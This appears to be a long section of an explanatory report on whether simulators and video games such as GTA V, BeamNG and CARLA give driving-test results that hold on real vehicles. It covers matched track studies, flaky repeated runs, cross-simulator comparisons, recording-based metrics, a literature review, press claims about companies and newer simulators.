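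In the game, Wu and colleagues' policy had covered 96% of the distance on obstacle courses. The difference between 96% and 71% can't be read as a reality gap, because the two figures belong to different policies. For the field test, the researchers removed a top-down camera view, changed the vision network and the type of commands, and retrained the policy in a different virtual landscape. The game vehicle was an ordinary car, while the Sabercat turns by driving the wheels on each side at different speeds. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can use a game to train a policy for a real vehicle, but it doesn't measure whether a policy's results in the game predict how well it will drive that vehicle.

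In *Demonstrating HOUND*, Talia, Schmittle and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of control software in simulation and on a physical car. HOUND is a one-tenth-scale off-road car with a safety system that limits steering to prevent rollovers. With the system on, a simulated small car drove 100 runs in BeamNG without a rollover. The physical car rolled over twice in about 12 kilometres of autonomous driving. But the BeamNG runs took place on flat ground and the real ones on four kinds of terrain, so the difference is weak evidence of how accurate BeamNG is.

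Talia and colleagues also checked the game's physics directly by recording about 100 seconds of real driving on flat tiles and comparing it with predictions from BeamNG and two simple mathematical models. BeamNG's errors were slightly smaller than the better model's for velocity and rotation, and much smaller for acceleration. These results are encouraging for a game, but the team did not repeat the check on rough ground.

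Racing teams have also used Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing game, to prepare software for real cars. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes how one team adjusted a car in the game to match the Dallara AV-21, a full-size autonomous race car, and used it to test planning and control software under changes in grip, wind and traffic. The team switched off parts of the perception software for these tests. The paper's description of this setup does not compare results in the game with results on a track.

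*A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024), which offers Assetto Corsa as a research platform, claims that experience from driving simulators can often transfer to a real car. That may well be true, but it concerns what a driver learns in a simulator rather than whether test results from one hold for a real car.

Research with GTA V is further from testing the same driver in the game and on a real vehicle. *Gradient-free Policy Architecture Search and Adaptation* (2017) describes a search for a driving policy with as few catastrophic failures as possible, and all of its experiments were in the game. Martinez and colleagues wrote that the most important way to validate their work further was to combine their GTA V images with real data, but that would still test perception rather than driving.

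*Two Is Better Than One* (2023) comes close to a matched test of BeamNG but does not use a physical car. It compares BeamNG and another simulator with the Donkey Car's simulator, which stands in for the real vehicle. To support this substitution, it cites a finding that three networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles in the Donkey Car simulator and on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues found the same for steering angles, but they also found that the car's position in the lane, which determines whether a run fails, differed significantly between the simulator and the physical car.

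A driving policy built for a simulator often can't run on a physical car. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) points out that many such policies need information that only a simulator can supply, such as a perfect overhead map, and give commands that suit only the simulated vehicle. BeamNG.AI, the driver in many of the road-design contests, has this problem because it is given the shape of the whole road in advance.

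Researchers have already worked out how to compare a camera-based policy such as DAVE-2 in simulation and on a physical vehicle. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (2022) evaluated several policies in both settings, starting the vehicle from each of seven sideways positions up to 1.5 metres off course. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) similarly tested overtaking in a simulator built from recorded driving and on a full-size Lexus.

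A useful test of a game could take as few as 59 track runs. Researchers would randomly choose 59 scenarios that the driver passed in the game and repeat them on a track. If the driver passed them all, the reliability formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road miles would give 95% confidence that it would fail on the track in fewer than 5% of the scenarios it passed in the game. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so 59 runs would take roughly 10 to 15 hours of track time, plus setup.

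### Images, steering, delay and other road users

Artificial images caused most of the wrong test results in the 2025 study. On the hard course, the end-to-end policy still failed every run with artificial images when a physical car replaced the simulated one. It passed every run with real images and virtual obstacles. Better tyre physics would therefore not have corrected the result on that course.

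Perception was also the modular policy's problem, but it made this policy do worse on the real vehicle than in simulation. When Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the policy passed all eight real runs on the hard course. The failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulator's depth readings were too clean.

The simulated car's steering was also inaccurate. Given identical commands, the physical car turned with an average radius of 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions. Yet when the modular policy was given the obstacle positions, its simulated and real paths differed by only about 25 centimetres. A policy that keeps checking its position can correct a moderate steering error as it drives.

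Errors are harder to correct when a vehicle is near the limit of grip. Han, Talia and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Models in the Aggressive Off-Road Driving Regime*, tested how well mathematical models predict a vehicle's path over a few seconds. On driving recorded in BeamNG, the largest error in each prediction averaged 22 metres for a model that ignored tyre slip and 12 metres for one that included it. On data from a full-size Polaris off-road vehicle, the averages were 29 and 17 metres. The models became less accurate as the driving became more aggressive, and the simplest model's accuracy fell fastest.

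The most important difference between simulation and reality therefore depends on the task. *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (2020), about a miniature race car, names the vehicle model as the main difficulty, whereas images had been the main difficulty in earlier work on ordinary driving. For the bend at 25 km/h, a tester should focus first on the camera images, but at 70 km/h the tyres matter at least as much.

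A physical car can also get the same test result as its simulated counterpart while driving less steadily. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) reports that a policy trained in simulation steered a small electric vehicle around obstacles in every real trial, but its path varied more from side to side than in the simulator. A strict out-of-bounds tolerance could turn some of those passes into failures.

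None of the three matched studies isolated the effect of delay. Stocco and colleagues suspected that the lag between a network's decision and the car's mechanical response made the physical car's path more jagged. Fremont and colleagues ran Apollo on different computers in the simulator and in the car, and listed timing among the possible causes of their mismatches. In the 2025 study, the driving software ran on the same workstation in every setting, which made the comparison fairer but removed any delay that a small onboard computer might have added.

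These tests provide the least evidence about other road users. The Donkey Cars drove without traffic, and Fremont and colleagues' pedestrian was a dummy that could not react to the car. A person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so its timing varied slightly between runs. That variation may have mattered a lot, because in four of the six unsafe track runs the planner had switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In the fifth, which ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the sixth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

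No matched study has tested a driving policy among drivers who react to its actions. This makes GTA V's traffic a weak point, and no one has measured how many wrong test results it would cause.

### Whether small cars can stand in for full-size ones

One reason to test with small cars is practicality. Stocco and colleagues ran 321 laps with a physical car, many of which ended off the track, while a day at GoMentum Station yielded about 25 runs. They estimate that a Donkey Car and its track cost about $500. HOUND costs about $3,000 and rolled over three times in 50 kilometres, damaging only a replaceable sensor mount, whereas any collision would have seriously damaged the Sabercat.

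A small car also has real sensors and motors, and its size may not matter much for testing whether simulated images mislead a neural network.

Because the Donkey Car is so small, its tests provide almost no evidence about sliding off a road at speed. At 1.4 metres per second in a bend with a one-metre radius, its sideways acceleration is about 2 m/s². A full-size car reaches the same acceleration at only 20 km/h in a bend with a 16-metre radius. Talia and colleagues also found that their simulated small car rolled over about 3.5 times faster than their large one, which leaves the software much less time to react.

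The surroundings are also simpler: an indoor track has no low sun, hills or rain, and the published small-car tests had no moving traffic. In their later review of the field, Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that driving a scaled vehicle does not by itself show that results transfer to a full-size one. In the 2025 study, the group acknowledged that its small car and plain graphics may have exaggerated the reality gap, but expected similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

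If a simulator gives wrong results for a toy car at walking pace, on a floor copied from photographs, nobody should trust it with a harder task until a test on that task shows it is accurate. But a simulator that gives correct results for the toy car could still be wrong about a wet bend at 70 km/h. The failure rates from small-car tests don't carry over to commercial driving systems either. The 29% figure for hidden failures in "Mind the Gap!" comes from three small networks tested with deliberately distorted images.

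## Whether simulators, repeated runs and recorded-data tests agree

Matched tests on a track are slow and expensive. Repeating a test in the same simulator, or running it in a different one, is much cheaper and shows whether the result changes. If a driving policy passes a bend in one run and fails it in another with the same settings, neither result alone is a good guide to how it will perform on the road. If two simulators consistently give different results for the same bend, at least one of them does not match what would happen on the real one.

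Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than disagreement, because simulated runs can agree with each other and still differ from real ones. In the 2025 matched tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the end-to-end policy failed all five simulated runs of the hard course but passed all five real ones.

### Identical tests with different verdicts

Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when the software hasn't changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is in CARLA and BeamNG. They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four setups, and 100 tests ten times each in a fifth, slower setup that used the Transfuser driving system. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once in ten runs.

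| Setup | Staying in lane | Avoiding vehicles | Avoiding fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG.AI in a town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG.AI on an empty road | 1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

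The two BeamNG setups used the same simulator and driver. On the empty road, which came from the road-design competitions, 9 of 1,000 lane verdicts changed between runs, compared with 669 in the town. Running each town test once exposed 240 lane failures, and running it ten times exposed 669. Because this matches the number of changed verdicts, every town test that failed must also have passed at least once.

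The low rate on the empty road is reassuring for the BeamNG competitions, but it was measured on random roads. A search tends to collect roads on which the car is close to the limit, where a few centimetres can change whether a test passes or fails. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure.

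#### Possible causes

Traffic is the most obvious explanation for the difference between the town and the empty road, but the map and scenery also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers could fix the type of the other vehicles and control the traffic lights in CARLA but not in BeamNG, so the repeated BeamNG runs may not have been quite identical. This weakens their conclusion that CARLA is the steadier simulator.

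Amini and colleagues suggest other causes, including timing, uncertainty in the physics models, and the random noise that both simulators add to camera images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds rendering and concurrency, in which several calculations run at once and may finish in a different order each time. Closed-loop driving can magnify tiny differences between runs. If one image reaches the policy slightly late, the policy steers later, the next image differs more, and the car may end up on the other side of the lane line.

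Some driving systems magnify these differences more than others. Pylot and Transfuser drove in the same simulator on comparable tests, but the verdicts on whether Transfuser stayed in its lane changed far more often. The researchers saw no randomness in either system's neural networks. They think Transfuser's single network is more sensitive to small changes in the image, while Pylot's separate controller can correct some errors.

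Some flaky tests are worth keeping, because not all of them are caused by simulator faults. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests in CARLA. In one, the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary differences that could also happen with a real car, such as hitting another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missing it in others.

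GTA V is more like the BeamNG town than the empty road, because testers can't fully control its traffic and its clock keeps running while the policy computes. Amini and colleagues didn't test GTA V, but a single pass or crash in its traffic deserves little weight until someone has repeated the run.

### How many repeats are enough

Amini and colleagues' simplest remedy was to run each test ten times and keep the worst result. This is a good way to look for faults, but it exaggerates how often a policy fails. A policy that fails 5% of its runs has a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten runs, and one that fails 10% has a 65% chance.

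Ten runs are also far too few to tell those two policies apart, since the better one will often fail once and the worse one will often not fail at all. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates, the number of runs needed for each policy is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For rates of 5% and 10%, this comes to

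7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 runs of each policy.

Determining whether a single policy fails 5% or 10% of the time takes about 185 runs. Comparing two policies would take 29 hours in the BeamNG town, where a run took about two minutes, and a week on one computer with Transfuser, at 12 minutes a run.

These numbers are valid only if each run is an independent sample. If a simulator repeats itself exactly, 430 runs of one bend give no more information than one run, and the tester has to vary something, such as the car's starting position. Even with a flaky simulator, whose results vary between identical runs, 430 runs of one bend measure the failure rate only on that bend. To estimate the rate over many roads, it is better to drive 430 different roads once each.

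Classifiers can reduce the number of runs needed to search for failures. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's results would vary noticeably if it were repeated. The one for BeamNG found 93% of such tests with almost no false positives. Using the classifiers to choose which tests to repeat cut a search from 10,000 runs to between 3,600 and 4,400, though it found slightly less severe results. But the training data came from ten runs of 1,000 tests in each setup, and the researchers warn that a classifier may not work for another simulator or driver. A team would have to reuse a classifier many times to make up for the work of training it.

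Repeating a test averages out chance variation in the score, but it can't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish a simulator's randomness from the reality gap because randomness makes the gap harder to measure but is not part of it.

### The same pedestrian in two simulators

Running a test in a second simulator can expose some errors that repeated runs in the first one miss. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a real driver-assistance system, in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators made for the car industry. PeVi uses a camera and another sensor to warn the driver about pedestrians ahead, but it does not brake or steer.

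The researchers used a deliberately simple scene in which a car drove along a straight street and a pedestrian crossed from the right. A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point to find cases in which the car and pedestrian came dangerously close. A test counted as a failure if PeVi had not detected the pedestrian and the two collided or nearly did. The researchers collected 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then replayed them in the other.

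| Where the search ran | Failures found | Failures that recurred in the other simulator | Passes found | Passes that recurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The two simulators produced similar totals, 229 and 236, but two thirds of the failures found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of those 151 cases, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. PeVi controlled nothing, so this difference must come from how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian, or from how the researchers converted the scenarios. In the other 45 cases, PeVi detected a pedestrian it had missed in PreScan. The two simulated pedestrians looked different, wore different clothes and ran with different arm movements, which may have affected the camera.

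It is unclear why failures carried over so much better in one direction. Timing may be part of the reason, because PeVi lost about a fifth of the messages that Pro-SiVIC sent it. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result, which they believe solved the problem.

The only clear pattern the two simulators shared was that PeVi did badly at high speed. In the searches, every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more ended in failure. Engineers could reasonably act on that, but they would have less reason to trust a finding about, say, pedestrians who run at a particular speed, because the simulators' results differed on such details.

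Scores based on positions were also more consistent than a score that depended on simulated sensors. The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning zone was the most consistent measure, and time to collision, which came from the sensor model, was the least. A tester who uses a game should therefore calculate lane departures and near misses from the vehicles' true positions wherever the game provides them.

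Borg and colleagues recommend against relying on a single simulator. They argue that if a system's performance doesn't carry over to another simulator, expecting it to carry over to the real world is too optimistic. The same argument applies to a list of failures from one commercial game, even if the number of failures looks plausible.

### What combining simulators gains

A tester can also compare two simulators and give less weight to failures that occur mainly in one. *Two is Better Than One* describes a method using BeamNG and a simulator from the online-education company Udacity. A program searches for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then runs every road in both. It groups the roads by their number of bends and their sharpest curvature, and multiplies each group's failure rates in the two simulators. A group where the policy fails on 80% of the roads in BeamNG and 10% in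 Udacity scores 0.08, while a group where it fails on 80% in both scores 0.64.

The product of the two simulators' failure rates is useful for ranking types of road, but it does not estimate how often the policy fails. If the true failure rate is 50% and both simulators report it correctly, the product is 0.25.

The combination predicted failures in the Donkey Car's simulator, which stood in for a physical car, better than either BeamNG or Udacity did alone.

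Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared simulators during the search for test roads. Their tool, MultiSim, runs the car on each new road in two simulators and favours roads where the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both, by a similar distance. They tested three camera-based lane-keeping networks with every pairing of the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators.

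They then reran a selection of the failures in the simulators that each search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed all five reruns in each of those simulators. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the older method of merging results afterwards and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

The difference between 47% and 70% overstates how much the search improved. A failure found with one simulator had to recur in two others, while a failure found by MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. Filtering the single-simulator failures through a second simulator would also have raised their validity rate. The comparison with merging is fairer because that method also used two simulators, and MultiSim's gain over it was five percentage points. With BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator as the pair, the validity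 rates were similar, but MultiSim found significantly more failures.

Still, the 47% figure is a reason for caution about results from a single simulator. More than half of the failures that a search found in one simulator did not recur reliably in both of the others, even though the researchers gave all three the same kind of road, grass and sunny weather.

A failure that occurs in all three simulators may still not occur on a real road. Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator both use the Unity engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors. BeamNG models vehicles as flexible, which makes it a more independent check. None of the tests in the three simulators included a worn lane marking or a dirty lens.

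The test road may also be unreasonable. Sorokin and colleagues show a road where a network left its lane in BeamNG and the Donkey Car simulator but not in Udacity. Its sharpest bend has a curvature of 0.24. If that is per metre, the radius is about four metres, which is tighter than most full-size cars can turn.

Counting only shared failures misses real failures that show up in only one simulator. If two simulators each catch 75% of real failures and wrongly fail 10% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, then counting only shared failures catches about 56% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of good runs.

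| Rule for a failure | Real failures caught | Good runs wrongly failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One simulator | 75% | 10% |
| Both simulators agree | 56% | 1% |
| Either simulator reports it | 94% | 19% |

The effects would be smaller with real simulators because they share some errors. Engineers with time to investigate only a few faults may prefer failures that occur in both simulators. A team deciding whether a policy is safe enough for a track should take a failure in either simulator seriously.

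BeamNG is easy to pair with another simulator because a program can build the same road in both from a list of points. GTA V's roads are already built, so a tester would have to measure a bend and rebuild it in the other simulator. That is probably worth doing for the few bends on which an important conclusion depends.

### Judging a driver from recordings

The easiest check is an open-loop test, in which the policy never drives. Codevilla and colleagues compared models' steering with recordings of an expert program in CARLA, and measured how well the errors predicted closed-loop driving. They trained 45 models with different amounts of data, network designs and training methods, and saved each at several stages of training. The models only steered, while the expert program set the speed. Each saved version attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on.

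The researchers calculated the correlation between each kind of steering error and the share of trips completed, using only the half of the versions with the lowest error. A perfect predictor would score −1, because larger errors should go with fewer completed trips.

| Recording | Error measure | Correlation with success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front camera | Mean squared error | −0.39 |
| Front camera, car pushed off course at times | Mean squared error | −0.54 |
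| Front camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | −0.77 |
| Front camera | Mean absolute error | −0.61 |
| Front camera | Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | −0.65 |

For the usual test, with a front camera and squared error, a straight-line relationship between the two scores accounts for only 15% of the variation in either one (the square of their correlation). With side cameras, it accounts for 59%. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so they show the road roughly as the policy would see it after turning off course. The test then checks whether the policy would steer back, which is hardly tested by front-camera recordings of good driving.

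These correlations may somewhat understate the true relationship. With only 25 trips, a policy that completes half its trips on average could easily score 40% or 60% by chance. Leaving out the worst half of the versions also narrows the range of results, which usually lowers a correlation.

#### How two models with similar error can drive differently

Codevilla and colleagues examined two models with similar average errors. Both often steered differently from the expert. One completed most of its trips, but the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

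An average hides mistakes like these. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, taken ten times a second. Model A is wrong by 0.02 radians (about one degree) on every frame, alternately to the left and to the right. Model B is perfect except on ten frames in a row, where it is wrong by 0.2 radians. Their mean squared errors are identical:

A: 1,000 × 0.02² / 1,000 = 0.0004

B: 10 × 0.2² / 1,000 = 0.0004

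With Model A, the car wobbles slightly but stays in its lane. Model B steers 11 degrees wrong for one second, which at 35 km/h could move the car more than three metres sideways, into oncoming traffic.

Errors in the same direction are more dangerous than errors that cancel out, so the researchers also tried adding up the errors over successive frames. The correlation was −0.61, no better than for plain absolute error.

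They also tested whether a developer could use recordings to make ordinary design choices, such as how deep to make a network. In 12 comparisons of two to four options, the option with the lowest squared error produced the best driving in six. Choosing at random would have found the best option between four and five times on average. Choosing by the size of the error relative to the size of the turn found it in ten.

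Newer work has not settled the question. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether current tests on recordings reflect how well a model drives on the road. It proposes another open-loop measure, which doesn't need detailed information about the scene or predictions of what other road users will do. The 2026 turning tests by Gao, Gao and colleagues are more direct evidence that the problem persists, because models that planned most turns well on recordings failed many of them in closed loop.

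Closed-loop scores don't always agree with each other either. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of trips completed but only 0.44 with the average distance covered towards the goal. A team that tests a policy in a game should therefore report several closed-loop scores. It can use recorded frames from the game to reject policies that make large steering errors, but it should test the rest by having them drive in the game before ranking them.

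## What researchers, developers and regulators now rely on

Researchers who study how well simulated driving tests match real ones now rarely use commercial games. The best count comes from an October 2026 review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The review also shows that researchers seldom check whether a test passed or failed in simulation would have the same result on a real road.

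### What 235 studies measured

In May 2026 the group searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for English-language work since 2018 on driving tests and the reality gap, and found 4,195 publications. The reviewers dropped about 1,000 because they could not verify that the publisher or venue used peer review. They dropped most of the others because they were not about the gap or only trained driving software.

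Of the 235 studies left, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it. Camera perception (56 studies) and realistic traffic (50) were the most common targets. Only nine studies dealt with moving a driving policy from simulation to a real driving system.

The field seems at first to have plenty of evidence, because 132 studies compared simulation directly with reality. But a comparison of simulated and real radar readings counts towards that total just as a comparison of crashes does. Most of the measures fell into four families, and a study could use several:

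| What the study compared | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor readings or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from at least two of the four families, and three used all four. Just eight reported how often a system passed, failed or had to hand back control, which is the closest of these measures to a test verdict.

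If the simulated camera image of the bend is too sharp, this changes the test's verdict only if it makes the policy steer differently enough to take the car past the out-of-bounds tolerance. Comparing images alone can't show whether that happens. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that measuring several things in one study doesn't establish the connection either, and that a smaller gap between simulation and reality does not prove that the verdicts agree. They could not tell from their data how many studies had traced an error through to a verdict. They ask future researchers to publish the full table of passes and failures in simulation and in the real world. Such a table could be drawn up from the Apollo and Donkey Car tests.

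Other researchers would struggle to fill in those tables themselves, since 80% of the studies reported no public code or data.

### How often commercial games appear

CARLA was by far the most common simulator, with 45 studies. IPG CarMaker and the Unity engine had 16 each, MATLAB/Simulink had 13 and the traffic simulator SUMO had 12. No commercial game was among the simulators that at least five studies used, so no single game can have appeared in more than four. (Unity is a game engine, not a game.)

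The count probably understates how much researchers have used games. The search covered papers from 2018 onward, so it missed the GTA V papers of 2016 and 2017. The reviewers also excluded work that only trained a driving model, as many of the game studies did. Still, the review covers the research that would have to establish a game's predictive validity, and games rarely appear in it.

### Which companies used Grand Theft Auto

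In an April 2017 Bloomberg story, Dana Hull called GTA V one of the simulation platforms that researchers and engineers "increasingly rely on" to test and train driving software. Other outlets reprinted the story under titles such as *Driverless cars are using Grand Theft Auto to learn how to drive* and, in the Daily Herald, *Driverless cars are learning from Grand Theft Auto*.

Hull's story connects GTA V with researchers at Darmstadt University of Technology and Intel Labs, and with Alain Kornhauser of Princeton, who worked on the GTA V dataset of Martinez and colleagues. It also mentions Ford, Waymo and the Toyota Research Institute, but doesn't connect them with the game. Ford appears only because it had promised driverless cars within about three years. Waymo had made a similar promise, and the Daily Herald version also describes how it used its own simulators. Engineers at the Toyota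 Research Institute ran their software through many miles of difficult weather and traffic.

On the day the Bloomberg story appeared, Cheromcha (2017) wrote in *Self-Driving Cars Are Learning From GTAV* that Waymo and Toyota Research were using the game's detailed world to simulate traffic, weather and accidents. Cheromcha cited Bloomberg, but Hull had not reported this.

Some coverage was more careful. Ackerman's *How Much Can Autonomous Cars Learn from Virtual Worlds?* described the University of Michigan experiment in which networks were trained on GTA V images to detect cars. He warned that success in simulation offers "very few guarantees" outside it, especially where physics is involved, and added that convincing graphics are much easier to produce than convincing physics.

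The documented links between companies and games are weaker than headlines suggest. Intel's is the clearest, because its researchers helped develop the method for extracting labelled images from games. Ford's link is through the UM Ford Center for Autonomous Vehicles at the University of Michigan, which features the GTA V dataset that Johnson-Roberson and colleagues made. This isn't evidence that Ford used the dataset in a product. According to The Register, Craig Quiter maintained DeepDrive's link to Universe while working for Otto, which Uber owned, but that doesn't show that Otto used the code.

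The evidence for Nio is NESN's 2017 report on Rockstar's reaction. Hull quoted Davide Bacchet, who led Nio's simulation work, on the value of repeating a scenario, but the quotation does not mention the game.

Companies also used other games. The Hungarian company AImotive used the racing game Project CARS to teach its driving software to recognise objects, according to GamesBeat's *AImotive demos recognition software for self-driving cars*. Valeo's researchers trained and evaluated a whole driving policy in World Rally Championship 6.

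| Company | Game | Documented link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | GTA V | Researchers extracted labelled images |
| Nio | GTA V | A press report named it as a user |
| Ford | GTA V | A university centre with Ford's name shares a set of game images |
| Otto | GTA V | An employee maintained code for the game |
| AImotive | Project CARS | Taught its software to recognise objects |
| Valeo | World Rally Championship 6 | Trained and scored an experimental policy |

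None of this is evidence that a carmaker used GTA V to decide whether a car was fit for the road. One may have done so privately, since companies don't publish all their test methods, but the 2017 stories are not a good reason to think so.

### CARLA and its benchmarks

CARLA gives testers the control over scenes, sensors and traffic that its developers found lacking in GTA V, and a shared simulator makes it easier to compare results between laboratories. Neither advantage shows that CARLA's results hold on real roads, and none of the three matched physical studies used it.

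Benchmarks built on CARLA have the same problem. Bench2Drive's 220 short routes make it easier to see which situations a policy can't handle, but the tests still depend on CARLA's tyre physics, graphics and traffic. Better routes and scoring rules won't correct any inaccuracies in these.

### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

Another approach, used by the 2024 benchmark NAVSIM, starts from recordings of real streets and falls between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. The original version takes a policy's plan for one recorded moment, calculates where the car would be over the next four seconds, and scores that path for collisions, progress and other qualities. The policy gets no new images during those four seconds, so small errors can't build up.

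In *DecoupleGS*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) set out to make recorded streets fully interactive. They criticise game engines because varied, detailed objects are costly to make by hand, and because the materials and physics differ visibly from real scenes. Their simulator uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. Ordinary splatting works badly for moving traffic because each object keeps the lighting of its original scene, so a car photographed at noon still looks sunlit when a tester puts it into a street at dusk.

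The system builds a scene in several steps:

1. It removes the moving objects from a recording and reconstructs the empty street.
2. It inserts separately captured cars, after discarding the blobs that contribute least to their appearance.
3. It uses a lane map to line up the traffic with the road, and estimates the ground height so that the wheels touch it.
4. It adjusts each car's colours to the surrounding light and adds a shadow.

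Li and colleagues measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If *e* is the typical error of a pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range, then

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1 / *e*),

so a higher figure means a closer match.

| Traffic | Ordinary splatting | DecoupleGS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 29.4 dB, 55 frames a second | 29.3 dB, 69 frames a second |
| Medium | 27.2 dB, 33 frames a second | 27.1 dB, 52 frames a second |
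| Heavy | 25.1 dB, 12 frames a second | 25.1 dB, 39 frames a second |

DecoupleGS is much faster than ordinary splatting, with almost no loss of quality. Its typical pixel error is about 3.4% in light traffic and 5.6% in heavy traffic. In a real-time test in heavy traffic, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.1 metres between images with ordinary splatting and 0.4 metres with DecoupleGS.

Pixel error is a poor guide to how a policy will drive, because a 5% error is harmless when spread over the sky but could change the steering when concentrated on a lane marking. DecoupleGS also seems to have the opposite weakness to BeamNG. It moves the ego vehicle to wherever the planner puts it next, so it apparently doesn't model tyres losing grip. It might be useful for testing whether low sun confuses a policy at the entrance to the bend, but not whether the car would slide off.

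There is independent evidence that recreating a real street in a simulator does not guarantee a reliable score. In the *LaWanle* tests, models did much worse outside their home simulator, even though all three simulators were built from recorded drives.

### Self-play on a large scale

In self-play, many copies of a driving policy drive on the same streets and learn from their encounters. In 2025, Apple researchers presented GIGAFLOW, which used this method without any recordings of human driving. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released an open-source counterpart on 3 December 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*).

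Valeo, which once trained a car in a rally game, is one of the three organisations behind the simulator OpenGigaflow. OpenGigaflow processes about 1.3 million steps of driving a second on one graphics card, so it could run the 140 million steps of the 2018 rally training in under two minutes. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the rally game had to draw a picture for every step and OpenGigaflow simulates traffic without camera images.

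The trained cars drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions (collisions or leaving the road) during self-play in CARLA's towns, equivalent to about three years of continuous driving at an average of 26 km/h. Charraut and colleagues point out that the cars were driving among copies of themselves on maps they had trained on. The result therefore does not show how they would handle other drivers.

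Benchmarks that the policy had not trained for are a better test. On CARLA's longest6 routes, OpenGigaflow scored 90 out of 100 in the first version of the benchmark and 61 in the second, where a rule-based planner scored 73. It also drove in nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded traffic, both with other cars that react to the policy and with cars that replay the recording whatever the policy does.

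| Policy | Other cars react | Other cars replay the recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| OpenGigaflow (self-play) | 91.8 | 87.5 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 82.7 | 89.6 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 76.1 | 84.6 |

On the same streets and with the same scoring method, OpenGigaflow beats Diffusion Planner by nine points when the traffic reacts and loses to it by two when it doesn't. OpenGigaflow trained among cars that responded to it and may rely on their response, while Diffusion Planner learned by copying recorded drivers and may be better suited to recorded traffic. Whatever the cause, a tester choosing between them has to know which kind of traffic is closer to how real drivers behave, and the scores don't measure that.

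All these results come from simulators. The high scores are good evidence that self-play policies can handle unfamiliar situations, but not that a simulator would rank two real cars correctly.

### The developers' own simulators

Large developers have had their own simulators for years. By 2017, Waymo could simulate more than 3 million miles a day, according to the Daily Herald. At that rate, it would have covered the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated in about three months. But Kalra and Paddock's formula applies only to miles that can reveal any failure a real road would, and simulated miles may not.

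Waymo also used simulation to interpret its road tests. When a safety driver took the wheel, engineers replayed the situation in simulation to predict what the car would have done without the intervention. This is a sensible method because the road test can't show that outcome, but the prediction is only as accurate as the simulation's models of the car and the people around it.

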